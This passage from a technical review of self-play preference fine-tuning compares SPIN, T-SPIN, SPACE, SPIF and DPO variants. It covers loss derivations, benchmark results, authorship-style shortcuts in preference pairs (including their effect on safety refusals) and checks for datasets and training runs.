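This has a theoretical cost that the paper doesn't discuss. Repeating the derivation of Theorem 5.4 without the second term gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

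If the old policy matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the new policy is uniform over all answers. The second term barely changes this. With a starting model at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the default settings, an exact round moves a policy that matches the dataset from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to about (0.31, 0.35, 0.35). So T-SPIN's loss does provide a signal at the data distribution, but the signal moves the policy away from it. In practice T-SPIN must depend on small learning rates and short rounds to stop well before the minimum.

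T-SPIN still scored higher than SPIN on the benchmarks. It raised Zephyr-7B's average from 38.56 to 43.47 over five rounds, while SPIN's best was 41.14. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average from 42.51 to 45.02, while SPIN never passed 42.60. Nearly nine tenths of the total gain on Zephyr came from two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval. GSM8K rose by 14.8 points, and IFEval rose by 28.3 from a very low 2.76.

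Ablations on Zephyr-7B removed each change in turn. Without the answers from the starting model, the average score after five rounds was 41.79 instead of 43.47. That version dipped in the second round but ended at its highest score. Its loss is also constant for identical strings, so this flaw evidently doesn't always cause a late decline. Restoring the reference model while keeping all three answers gave lower scores than T-SPIN in every round. Varying $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 1 made little difference in the second round.

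T-SPIN takes slightly more computation to train than SPIN. The starting model generates its answers only once, and T-SPIN doesn't keep a reference model in memory, but the policy has to process three answers per prompt instead of two. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, T-SPIN needs 9 units per prompt, compared with 8 for SPIN.

### Limits within the loss

Li and colleagues' own variant of SPIN, self-play imitation finetuning (SPIF), limits the implicit reward by giving each kind of answer a fixed target:

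$$L_{\text{SPIF}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y_w) - \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y_l) + \tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The constant $c$ sets the targets, and the last term, averaged over both kinds of answer, holds the policy near its previous version. If each answer's reward could vary freely, the first two terms would be smallest at

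$$\hat r(y) = \frac1c \cdot \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y) + \pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

This always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$, no matter how rare the answer was under the old policy, and is zero when the two distributions match. The gradient norm in Li and colleagues' runs typically stayed between 10 and 100, steadier than SPIN's.

Three other fixes from work on ordinary DPO directly target the chosen answer's falling probability. The best known adds an SFT term for the chosen answer, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics. Cho and colleagues warn that this term soon dominates the DPO term. With a weight of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability is at least ten times as large as the DPO term's.

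DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r(y_w)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, instead limits what the loss can gain from the rejected answer. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

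$$L_{\text{BDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\hat r(y_w) - \beta\log\frac{m\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With $m = 0.5$, the fraction in the second term can't fall below one half, even if the policy stops producing the rejected answer. Any further decrease in the loss has to come from making the chosen answer more probable. For a single pair, the chosen answer therefore keeps at least half of its original probability, as long as the loss never rises above its starting value.

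Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ready-made preference pairs with four methods and compared their IFEval scores. Bounded-DPO scored 74.28, DPO with an SFT term 73.53, plain DPO 72.73 and DPO-Positive 72.46. On the 0.5B model, Bounded-DPO was again first at 27.15, but DPO-Positive was second at 26.46. Each result comes from one run with a single round of training, so these methods are reasonable but unproven candidates for repeated rounds that use the model's own answers as rejected examples.

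### How well the results hold up elsewhere

The six people who wrote the SPACE paper also worked on T-SPIN, and both methods use the same 7B models and 50,000 examples from the same collection. On the eight benchmarks shared by the papers, the two methods are about equal on Mistral-7B after five rounds, with SPACE scoring 50.8 and T-SPIN 51.0. On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN leads by 48.9 to 47.1, and nearly all of that lead comes from IFEval. Scores on IFEval are especially unstable. After five rounds of SPIN, Zephyr scored 11.75 on it in one paper and 22.88 in the other.

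Li and colleagues provide an outside test of SPACE, with three models and five random seeds. These are the averages over Arc, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande after three rounds:

| Model | Start | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIF does best, though its developers ran the comparison. SPACE beats SPIN on all three models, but only by 0.3 to 0.9 points. In the original SPACE experiments, it led SPIN by 1.1 points on Mistral-7B over the same four benchmarks and number of rounds. Much of SPACE's overall advantage in those experiments came from GSM8K and IFEval, which these averages leave out.

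SPIN showed no sign of collapse, improving in every round on the two smaller models and falling by only 0.1 points in the third round on Qwen3-14B. However, SPIN peaked in the third round in most of the earlier runs, so a decline might have started later. Li and colleagues did not test T-SPIN, so its results still come only from the team that developed it.

### What to log and when to stop

Training software usually plots implicit rewards, but these return to zero whenever a new round replaces the reference model. Suppose the chosen answers lose 8 units of log-probability in each of four rounds. At $\beta = 0.1$, every round's plot ends at a harmless-looking −0.8, while the answers have become about 80 trillion times less likely ($e^{32}$). It is safer to set aside a few hundred prompts before the first round and measure the following on them throughout:

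- The log-probability of the dataset's answers compared with the starting model, in total and per token.
- The implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers as separate curves, because the margin alone hides a fall in both.
- The loss on pairs from these prompts, with negatives from the policy at the start of the round.
- The length of new answers, how often they repeat phrases, and how often they are identical to the dataset's.

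The loss on these held-out pairs is the most direct test of whether the policy has anything left to learn from another round. It starts at $\log 2 = 0.693$ for SPIN, or 1.386 for SPACE with one negative per answer. If the training loss falls but the held-out loss doesn't, the policy is memorizing individual strings, and the round should end. A falling held-out loss shows that the two kinds of answer still differ systematically, but learning that difference may not improve the model.

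If the chosen answers keep losing probability, raising $\beta$ to about 1 and making fewer passes over the data are the easiest things to try, since neither needs new code. SPACE is the next option to try, because it acts directly on the chosen answer and an independent test supports it. Mixing in the previous round's negatives is also easy, but there is less evidence for it.

Three rounds are a sensible number to plan for. SPACE made 85% of its five-round gain on Mistral-7B in the first three, and T-SPIN made 86% of its gain on Zephyr-7B in the same span. On Mistral-7B, however, T-SPIN made more than half of its gain in the last two rounds. It is worth keeping every round's checkpoint and choosing between them on a validation set separate from the final benchmarks. A difference of less than about a point between rounds doesn't justify continuing or stopping unless a second training run confirms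 it, and scores on individual benchmarks such as GSM8K and IFEval can vary by far more than that.

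## When the model learns who wrote the answer instead of what makes it good

Under fixed-chosen pairing, one author writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Any writing habit that distinguishes the two authors, such as a common opening phrase or frequent bullet points, also predicts which answer is chosen. The policy can therefore lower the DPO loss by copying the chosen author's habits, without learning what makes an answer good.

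SPIN trains a model to match the dataset, including its style. When a developer instead wants better answers and uses authorship as a stand-in for quality, the model can take a shortcut by copying the style without improving its answers.

Suppose a teacher opens 90% of its answers with "Certainly" and the policy does so in 1% of its own. The teacher is right 80% of the time and the policy 60%, and the opening has no connection with being right. This table gives the lowest average loss the policy can reach if its implicit rewards depend only on the features listed:

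| Features the policy uses | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Correctness | 0.646 |
| Opening phrase | 0.083 |
| Both | 0.077 |

Learning the opening phrase alone removes 88% of the loss, while learning correctness alone removes only 7%. Once the policy has fully learned the phrase, a pair in which only the chosen answer has it gets a weight of about 0.001. The policy can then learn almost nothing about correctness from such pairs, which make up 89% of the data.

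### Copied emojis and digits

Huang and Goyal (2025) observed this kind of copying in *DCRM*, where they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, always preferring Gemma-2-9B's answer to Mistral-7B's. The model's raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-controlled rate rose slightly. They then compared how often each token appeared in the model's answers before and after training. Five of the ten tokens that increased most were emoji tokens, and most of the others were formatting marks such as asterisks. Gemma's answers contained far more of these symbols than Mistral's.

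The policy wrote neither answer in that experiment. In the next, Huang and Goyal borrowed SPIN's set-up for GSM8K, using human solutions as the chosen answers and Llama-2-7B-Chat's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20% after training. The trained model repeated itself, wrote nonsensical calculations and used more digits, a habit the researchers trace to the human solutions. Wrong labels can't explain much of this drop. A model that solves about a quarter of the problems gets most of them wrong, so most of its solutions were correctly labelled as rejected.

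The researchers also kept the Gemma and Mistral answers but used a reward model to choose between them, so Gemma's answer was chosen in roughly 70% of pairs instead of all of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 8.9 before training on Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by a judge model. It scored 6.7 after training on the original pairs and 10.6 after training on the relabeled ones. Relabeling weakens the link between author and label, but it also corrects wrong labels, so this result doesn't show how much each effect contributed. The same ambiguity affects the largest study of the problem.

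### Safety training with one author per side

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of building pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then used each method to build a set of pairs from 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, and ran DPO for three passes at $\beta = 0.1$.

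For the safety test they gave each model 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an answer with a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

| Chosen / rejected | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen / own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
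| GPT-4o / own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Larger model / own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Best / worst from six small models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Best / worst from all 11 models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Own best / own worst | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

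A reward model picked the answers that the table calls best and worst. The first three rows, which use fixed-chosen pairing, have the highest rates for every model. The rate is between 0.30 and 0.66 when GPT-4o's answers are the chosen ones, and between 0.01 and 0.29 when the policy writes both answers. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset.

The closest control compares the first row with the original human-labeled pairs. Both use the same prompts and the same chosen answers, which people had picked from the output of Alpaca-type models, and only the rejected answers differ. Replacing the original rejected answers with the policy's own raised the rate from 0.27 to 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 27 to 37 percentage points across the six models. With 100 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely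 to explain the increase. The quality of the chosen answers can't explain it, because those answers didn't change.

General abilities hardly changed on average. In a separate set of runs on UltraFeedback prompts, the average over five benchmarks varied by at most 0.02 between methods for any one model. Some individual scores differed more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen examples, Mistral-7B v0.3 scored lower on MMLU than with the original pairs (0.37 against 0.47) but higher on TruthfulQA (0.50 against 0.39). Because these were different training runs on different prompts, they don't show that the same model kept its abilities while losing its caution.

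The harm measure should also be interpreted with some caution. When asked for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, one model only described what such a script should be able to do, and GPT-4o gave that answer a 5. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases. By that measure, pairs from all 11 models did best or tied for best on every model, and Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with its own pairs (0.66) than with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen examples (0.64).

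### Evidence for the shortcut

Wang and colleagues blame the shortcut, partly because of how the training loss behaved. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. It fell slowly when the policy wrote both the chosen and rejected answers.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. On the self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped. Across the models and datasets, the harmful-response rate was lowest where the classifier did moderately well. The researchers suggest that very easy pairs encourage the model to learn the shortcut, while pairs that the classifier can barely separate provide too weak a signal about safety.

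The classifier shows that a shortcut existed, but not that the policy learned to use it. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions are also easy to tell apart, and the difference between them is one a developer would want the model to learn.

The next step was to look for the particular feature, using the pairs with human-chosen answers and a baseline rate of 0.51:

| Change to the pairs | Harmful-response rate |
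|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers | 0.49 |
| Removed stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 0.60 |
| Kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt | 0.53 |

None of these changes helped. With 100 prompts, differences this small could be noise, and the researchers tried the changes one at a time, so a combination of features could still be responsible. Word choice could also be responsible, since none of the controls changed it. But given these failures, the explanation could also have little to do with style.

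### Were the rejected answers good refusals?

All six models had been through safety SFT before DPO began, so their own answers to harmful requests may often have been good refusals. Fixed-chosen pairing would have labeled those refusals as rejected, along with everything else the models wrote.

The formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss shows how much damage this could do. Suppose the policy refuses 80% of harmful requests and the source of the chosen answers refuses 60%. At $\beta = 1$, an exact round brings the policy down to 60%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these runs, the formula gives

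$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times \left(\frac{1.5}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0002$$

and the policy practically stops refusing. Real training stops well short of this minimum, but the direction is the same. Fixed-chosen pairing makes refusals rarer whenever the policy refuses more often than the chosen answers do.

This account fits the human-chosen answers well, because a person who picks the better of two answers may be picking the less harmful of two harmful ones. It fits GPT-4o's answers less well if GPT-4o refused nearly all of the requests. Many pairs would then contain two refusals that differ mainly in style, so the model could use the shortcut again. The policy could also lose its own way of refusing before it had reliably learned GPT-4o's.

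The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes the opposite side effect. The chosen answers were all human-written refusals, and the model ended up refusing too often.

The closest control can't settle the matter, because swapping in the policy's own answers changes both the author and, possibly, the share of good refusals among the negatives. Four measurements could:

| Measurement | If the shortcut is to blame | If rejected refusals are to blame |
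|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate after SFT, before DPO | About as high as after DPO | Much lower than after DPO |
| Share of refusals among the rejected answers | May be low | High |
| Rate after dropping pairs with a safe rejected answer | Still high | Much lower |
| Rate after one model paraphrases both answers, with labels unchanged | Much lower | Still high |

The first test would take almost no effort, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. They also describe a variant in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the policy's, but don't include it in their result tables. This variant would still use answers from both models while protecting good refusals. Until someone runs these tests, the safest reading is that pairing a fixed chosen answer with the policy's own answer as the rejected one can undo safety training, for one or both of these reasons.

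### Revising the policy's own answer

One remedy is to make the two answers more alike. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve it with as few changes as possible. In this procedure, which they call CLAIR, the revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

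In one example, the policy was judging a table of five restaurants and wrote that two were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three and kept the outline of the answer. It also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a "minimal" revision can reflect the reviser's habits.

For comparison, the researchers built pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer to the same prompt without seeing the policy's. Both datasets have the same chosen author and the same rejected one. The table gives the average change on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 checkpoints per run. The two numbers in each cell are for two versions of the benchmark:

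| Chosen answer | Shared tokens | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | 43% | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | 24% | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| Policy's own, picked by a judge | 39% | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 |

With DPO, revisions did 5 to 7 points better than fresh answers. SFT on the fresh answers alone raised the scores by 0.5 and 2.7, but training on them with the policy's own answers as negatives lowered them. This is better evidence against unrelated pairs than the safety results, since GPT-4-turbo was the stronger model throughout. It is still somewhat ambiguous, because a revision is more likely than a fresh answer to improve on the particular answer it replaces.

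Plain DPO still gained little from the revisions and lost ground on one version of the benchmark. The best results needed APO-zero, a loss that moves each answer's implicit reward separately:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\sigma(\hat r(y_w)) + \sigma(\hat r(y_l))\big]$$

APO-zero favors a more probable chosen answer as well as a wider margin over the rejected one. Training on CLAIR pairs also lengthened the model's AlpacaEval answers by 520 characters with APO-zero, compared with 966 with DPO. Favoring a more probable chosen answer could matter for revisions, which can differ only slightly from the originals. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, says DPO is especially prone to lowering the chosen answer's probability when the two answers are nearly identical. The developers preferred DPO-Positive, which has a penalty that counters this.

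The benchmark results for revisions and fresh answers were far apart, but the training curves did not show this difference. The implicit rewards on held-out pairs looked very similar for both.

*HII-DPO* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, narrows the contrast further. It pairs two of the model's own answers that are identical until one sentence, where one answer names only objects in the picture and the other mentions something that isn't there. The gradients from the shared opening cancel exactly.

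### Chosen answers that are too far from the policy

A revision also tends to stay closer to text the policy might write. This matters because the DPO loss requires only a change in the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can stop pushing up an improbable chosen answer long before the policy is likely to produce it.

Suppose a chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −400 and a rejected one with −150, and training raises the first by 20 and lowers the second by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now 4 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. The rejected answer, at −170, is still far more likely under the policy than the chosen one, at −380.

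Several papers on vision-language models describe this problem but give flawed explanations for it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the policy can never learn a chosen answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, because the KL divergence would become infinite. But a softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and raising an answer's probability from $e^{-400}$ to 1% adds only about 4 to the divergence.

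The implicit reward of such an answer starts at zero, as it does for every answer, so every pair starts with the same weight. Two later papers say otherwise and disagree about the sign. Zhang, Li and colleagues' *P²-DPO* (2026) says the reward goes to plus infinity, which would cancel the gradient, while Zhao and Li's *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) says it collapses to large negative values.

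The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct image descriptions written by LLaVA-1.5 models, changing as little as possible. They ran SFT on the corrected answers and on reference answers from the dataset, and then DPO with the model's original descriptions as negatives. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with invented content on a benchmark called AMBER:

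| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO without that SFT | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

The two stages together did far better than either alone, with only 4,800 examples. On 200 heavily revised answers, DPO alone hardly changed their average log-probability, while the two-stage version clearly raised it. But the two-stage version also reduced the share of objects in the pictures that the 7B model's descriptions covered, from 51.6% to 47.9%. The loss also had terms that plain DPO lacks, including one that supports the chosen answer's probability, so plain DPO might gain less from the SFT stage.

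SFT on the chosen answers moves the policy closer to them, but it doesn't change an existing dataset. Yang and colleagues had sampled their rejected answers from the model before SFT, so SFT left the style difference between the chosen and rejected answers unchanged. Sampling new rejected answers after SFT would reduce it.

SPIN takes its rejected answers from a model already fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the chosen answers. Huang and Goyal's GSM8K experiment started from a general chat model instead, so the human solutions and the model's own may have differed much more in style. That could partly explain why SPIN raised GSM8K scores while their version lowered them.

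### Letting the policy write both answers

If the policy writes both answers, authorship can't predict which one is labeled as chosen, and the chosen answer is text the policy can plausibly produce. The chosen answer must then be better for some reason other than who wrote it. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), for example, uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each of the model's samples is to contain invented content.

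Zhao and Li worry that two samples from the same policy often share the same mistakes, which leaves the policy little to learn from comparing them. In their method, the policy describes an image, a stronger model points out the main error in a short hint, and the policy answers again with the hint in its prompt. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the second answer to the first, with the hint removed from the prompt. The policy writes both answers, so the chosen one draws on the stronger model's knowledge but contains its wording only where the policy copies from the hint.

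Zhang and colleagues create preference pairs mainly by changing the image. The policy writes the chosen answer from a specially designed prompt, the image, and a crop of the image's important region. It writes the rejected answer from the original prompt and the image with that region partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts an answer to a clean image with an answer to a noisy one. They discard pairs in which either answer has high perplexity, meaning that it is improbable text. They also require the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities to fall within a set range.

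The pairs in RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected a model's descriptions, averaged −58.5 on a measure of fit with the base model, where a large negative value means a poor fit. The two kinds of self-generated pair averaged 12.4 and 45.6. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on the human-corrected pairs lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 34.5%, and the new method lowered it to 26.7%.

Part of that gain came from an added loss that ties the chosen answer to the visual evidence, rather than from the pairs. In an ablation, the rate was 33.1% without this loss and 29.3% with the full method. That 3.8-point difference is about half the method's 7.8-point lead over the human-corrected pairs.

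### Checking a dataset before training

A classifier like Wang and colleagues' takes minutes to train, so it makes sense to train one before running DPO. A high score alone isn't a reason to discard the data, because good and bad answers should differ. The aim is to find out whether an answer's author predicts its label even where its quality doesn't.

1. Set aside a fifth of the prompts. On the rest, train a logistic regression to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, using word counts, punctuation and length, and test it on the prompts set aside. Accuracy near 50% means that these features don't give the label away.
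2. Train a second classifier to tell the two authors apart on easy questions that both answer correctly. Apply it to the preference pairs unchanged. If it identifies the chosen answer almost every time, style is enough to predict the label.
3. Find a few hundred prompts where a judge or an answer check prefers the policy's answer to the teacher's. If the first classifier still picks the teacher's answer, it has learned the author.
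4. List the tokens whose share of the text differs most between chosen and rejected answers, as Huang and Goyal did. Emojis, list symbols and stock openings at the top of the list are a warning.
5. On safety prompts, count the refusals on each side. If the rejected answers contain more of them than the chosen ones, don't train on the pairs as they are.

No one has established an accuracy at which a dataset becomes unsafe. Wang and colleagues found the lowest harmful-response rates at moderate separability, but they changed both the source of the answers and the labeling rule at the same time, so their curve doesn't provide a cutoff.

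Huang and Goyal offer a score for individual pairs that combines quality and distance:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \tfrac12}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. DCRM is high when a small change to the text makes a large difference to the reward. Its average over a dataset correlated at 0.59 with the change in length-controlled AlpacaEval scores after training. Selecting pairs from a pool of Gemma and Mistral answers by DCRM instead of the reward gap alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 16.2 to 16.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 21.7 to 24.5 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

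If the classifiers' predictions track who wrote an answer rather than how good it is, a judge can relabel the pairs, or a stronger model can revise the policy's answers. If the chosen answers have much lower log-probabilities per token than the policy's own, the policy should first go through SFT on the chosen answers, and the resulting model should then generate new rejected ones. Running the classifiers again on the new pairs shows whether the fix worked.

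## Testing whether the negatives caused the gain

Benchmark scores may rise after training on checked pairs for reasons unrelated to the rejected answers. The policy was also trained on the chosen answers again, received more updates and may have adapted to a new prompt format. Any of these can raise scores, so the developer needs comparison runs in which only the rejected answers differ.

### The runs to compare

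Four runs separate the main causes. All of them start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, prompt template and chosen answers.

| Run | Rejected answers |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | None |
| Fresh own negatives | The policy's, renewed every few updates |
| Stale own negatives | The policy's, sampled once before training |
| Borrowed negatives | Another model's, sampled once, similar in quality and length to the stale ones |

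Comparing fresh own negatives with SFT alone shows whether rejecting the policy's answers adds anything to imitating the chosen ones. Comparing fresh with stale negatives isolates the effect of their age, if both runs replace the reference model at the same points in training. Comparing stale with borrowed negatives shows the effect of authorship, because neither set changes during training. To match these two sets for quality, the developer can pick a borrowed answer with about the same reward score as the policy's own answer to that prompt. For math problems, both answers should also be wrong.

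A fifth run, SFT with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, is also worth adding. By Theorem 4.5, negatives freshly sampled from the model itself should have roughly the same effect as this penalty, which may achieve it with less compute.

The comparison with SFT should also account for training computation. By the count used earlier for SPIN and T-SPIN, SFT uses 3 units per prompt and DPO uses 8. With equal passes over the data, DPO gets 2.7 times as much training computation, not counting the computation needed to generate negatives. It is safest to run SFT twice, once with equal passes and once with equal computation, and to tune the learning rate separately for each method. Many of the differences below are smaller than one point, so each run should also be repeated with several random seeds.

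### SFT in the original SPIN experiment

Chen and colleagues trained their starting model for one more epoch on UltraChat200k with supervised fine-tuning. Its average score over six benchmarks fell from 58.14 to 57.23, while one round of SPIN on the same starting model raised the average to 60.80.

A shortage of data can't explain this, because the SFT run covered all 200,000 dialogues and SPIN used the first exchange of only 50,000. The two also used similar amounts of computation. By the count above, SFT used about 600,000 units, even if each dialogue counts as a single exchange, and SPIN's two passes used 800,000.

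The learning rate is a more likely problem. The extra SFT epoch lowered the model's scores by 3.0 points on MMLU and 2.7 on Arc, which both depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining. Drops like these are typical when the learning rate is too high. Chen and colleagues report the learning rate for SPIN but not for this SFT run. They also trained Mistral-7B on the dataset for three epochs in a row, and the second and third epochs added no more than one point. This suggests that SFT had probably stopped helping, but it's less clear that more of it had to do harm.

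### The same model with the opposite result

In their T-SPIN experiments, Wang and colleagues also ran SFT on Zephyr-7B with UltraChat200k, and the GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 42.25. In Chen and colleagues' run, it had fallen from 26.76 to 25.85.

| Training of Zephyr-7B | Chosen answers | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of the other eight | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.85 | 2.76 | 44.6 | 38.56 |
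| SFT | 200,000 | 42.25 | 19.31 | 44.8 | 42.01 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 50,000 | 32.47 | 7.95 | 44.7 | 39.84 |
| SPIN, round 3 (its best) | 50,000 | 36.62 | 14.46 | 45.0 | 41.14 |
| T-SPIN, round 2 | 50,000 | 40.64 | 26.98 | 44.7 | 42.56 |
| T-SPIN, round 5 | 50,000 | 40.67 | 31.08 | 45.4 | 43.47 |

SFT on the full dataset beat SPIN's best round. Wang and colleagues also ran SFT on 50,000 examples, which gives a comparison with equal data. After two passes, SFT scored 40.65, higher than two rounds of SPIN (39.84) but lower than two rounds of T-SPIN (42.56).

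T-SPIN used far more computation than SFT to get this lead. By the same count, its two rounds took 2.5 times as much as SFT's two passes if each round made one pass over the data, and 5 times as much if each made two. Without the comparison with the starting model's answers, T-SPIN's second-round score fell to 39.45, below SFT's. So training the policy only to prefer the dataset's answer to its own was not enough to beat SFT by the second round.

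The more serious problem is that two benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval, account for 95% of SFT's total gain and 97% of T-SPIN's gain after two rounds. On the other eight benchmarks, all rows of the table are within 0.8 points of each other.

### A starting model with a format problem

Zephyr's IFEval score of 2.76 is suspiciously low. Zephyr is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat200k, and Mistral-7B itself scores 23.63. When Wang and colleagues ran their own SFT on Mistral-7B with the same dataset, IFEval rose to 33.22 and GSM8K reached 43.69. The two fine-tuned models differ by 30 points on IFEval and 18 on GSM8K, despite sharing a base model and training data.

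The prompt format probably explains much of this. Hugging Face trained Zephyr with special markers around each turn of a conversation, but the self-play experiments used the plain headings "Instruction" and "Response" instead. Without the markers, a model may continue the text rather than carry out the request, as Zephyr did when it responded to a request for a thank-you card with a list of ten questions. GSM8K and IFEval are especially sensitive to this because the model has to write out its answer, while most of the other benchmarks only compare the probabilities of given options.

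If this explanation is right, the table mainly measures how quickly each method teaches Zephyr a new format. Self-play would have an easy task in the first round, because many rejected answers would be obviously off target. But one rejected answer, the starting model's response about commuters in Southampton, was fluent and relevant, though its figures were doubtful.

The format problem also affects the original SPIN result. GSM8K accounted for about two fifths of SPIN's gain over four rounds. The final GSM8K score, 38.97, is close to the 37.68 that Wang and colleagues measured for plain Mistral-7B in their SPACE experiments, so SPIN may have mostly restored an ability that Zephyr already had. Restoring that ability can't explain the whole gain, since SPIN also ended with 54.90 on TruthfulQA and 65.87 on Arc, well above Mistral's 42.62 and 61.01.

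The difference in format might also explain why the extra SFT epoch didn't improve the GSM8K score. If that run kept Zephyr's format, it gave the model no practice with SPIN's. Repeating the run in SPIN's format at a few learning rates would test both explanations and would require no generated answers.

### When the chosen answers are new

Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the best available answers with DPO on the same answers paired with fresh negatives. The prompts were new to their starting model. They trained for two passes over the data with each method and used a learning rate twice as high for SFT as for DPO.

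| | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, fresh own negatives | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, fresh own negatives | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |

Pan and colleagues call the two methods nearly identical. The differences are small, but DPO scores higher in nine out of ten comparisons, and each score is an average of three runs. Its mean advantage is 0.7 points on UltraFeedback and 0.3 on Open Assistant 2. Fresh negatives may well have a real effect, but it is far smaller than the 23 points that SFT alone added on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback. DPO also used more computation, so SFT might close the gap with another pass or a better learning rate.

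Mistral-7B is a second case in which the chosen answers were new to the model, because it hadn't been through SFT. In the T-SPIN experiments, SFT on 200,000 answers raised the model's average across ten benchmarks from 42.51 to 44.17. SPIN, using 50,000 answers, never scored above 42.60. T-SPIN did not overtake SFT until its fourth round.

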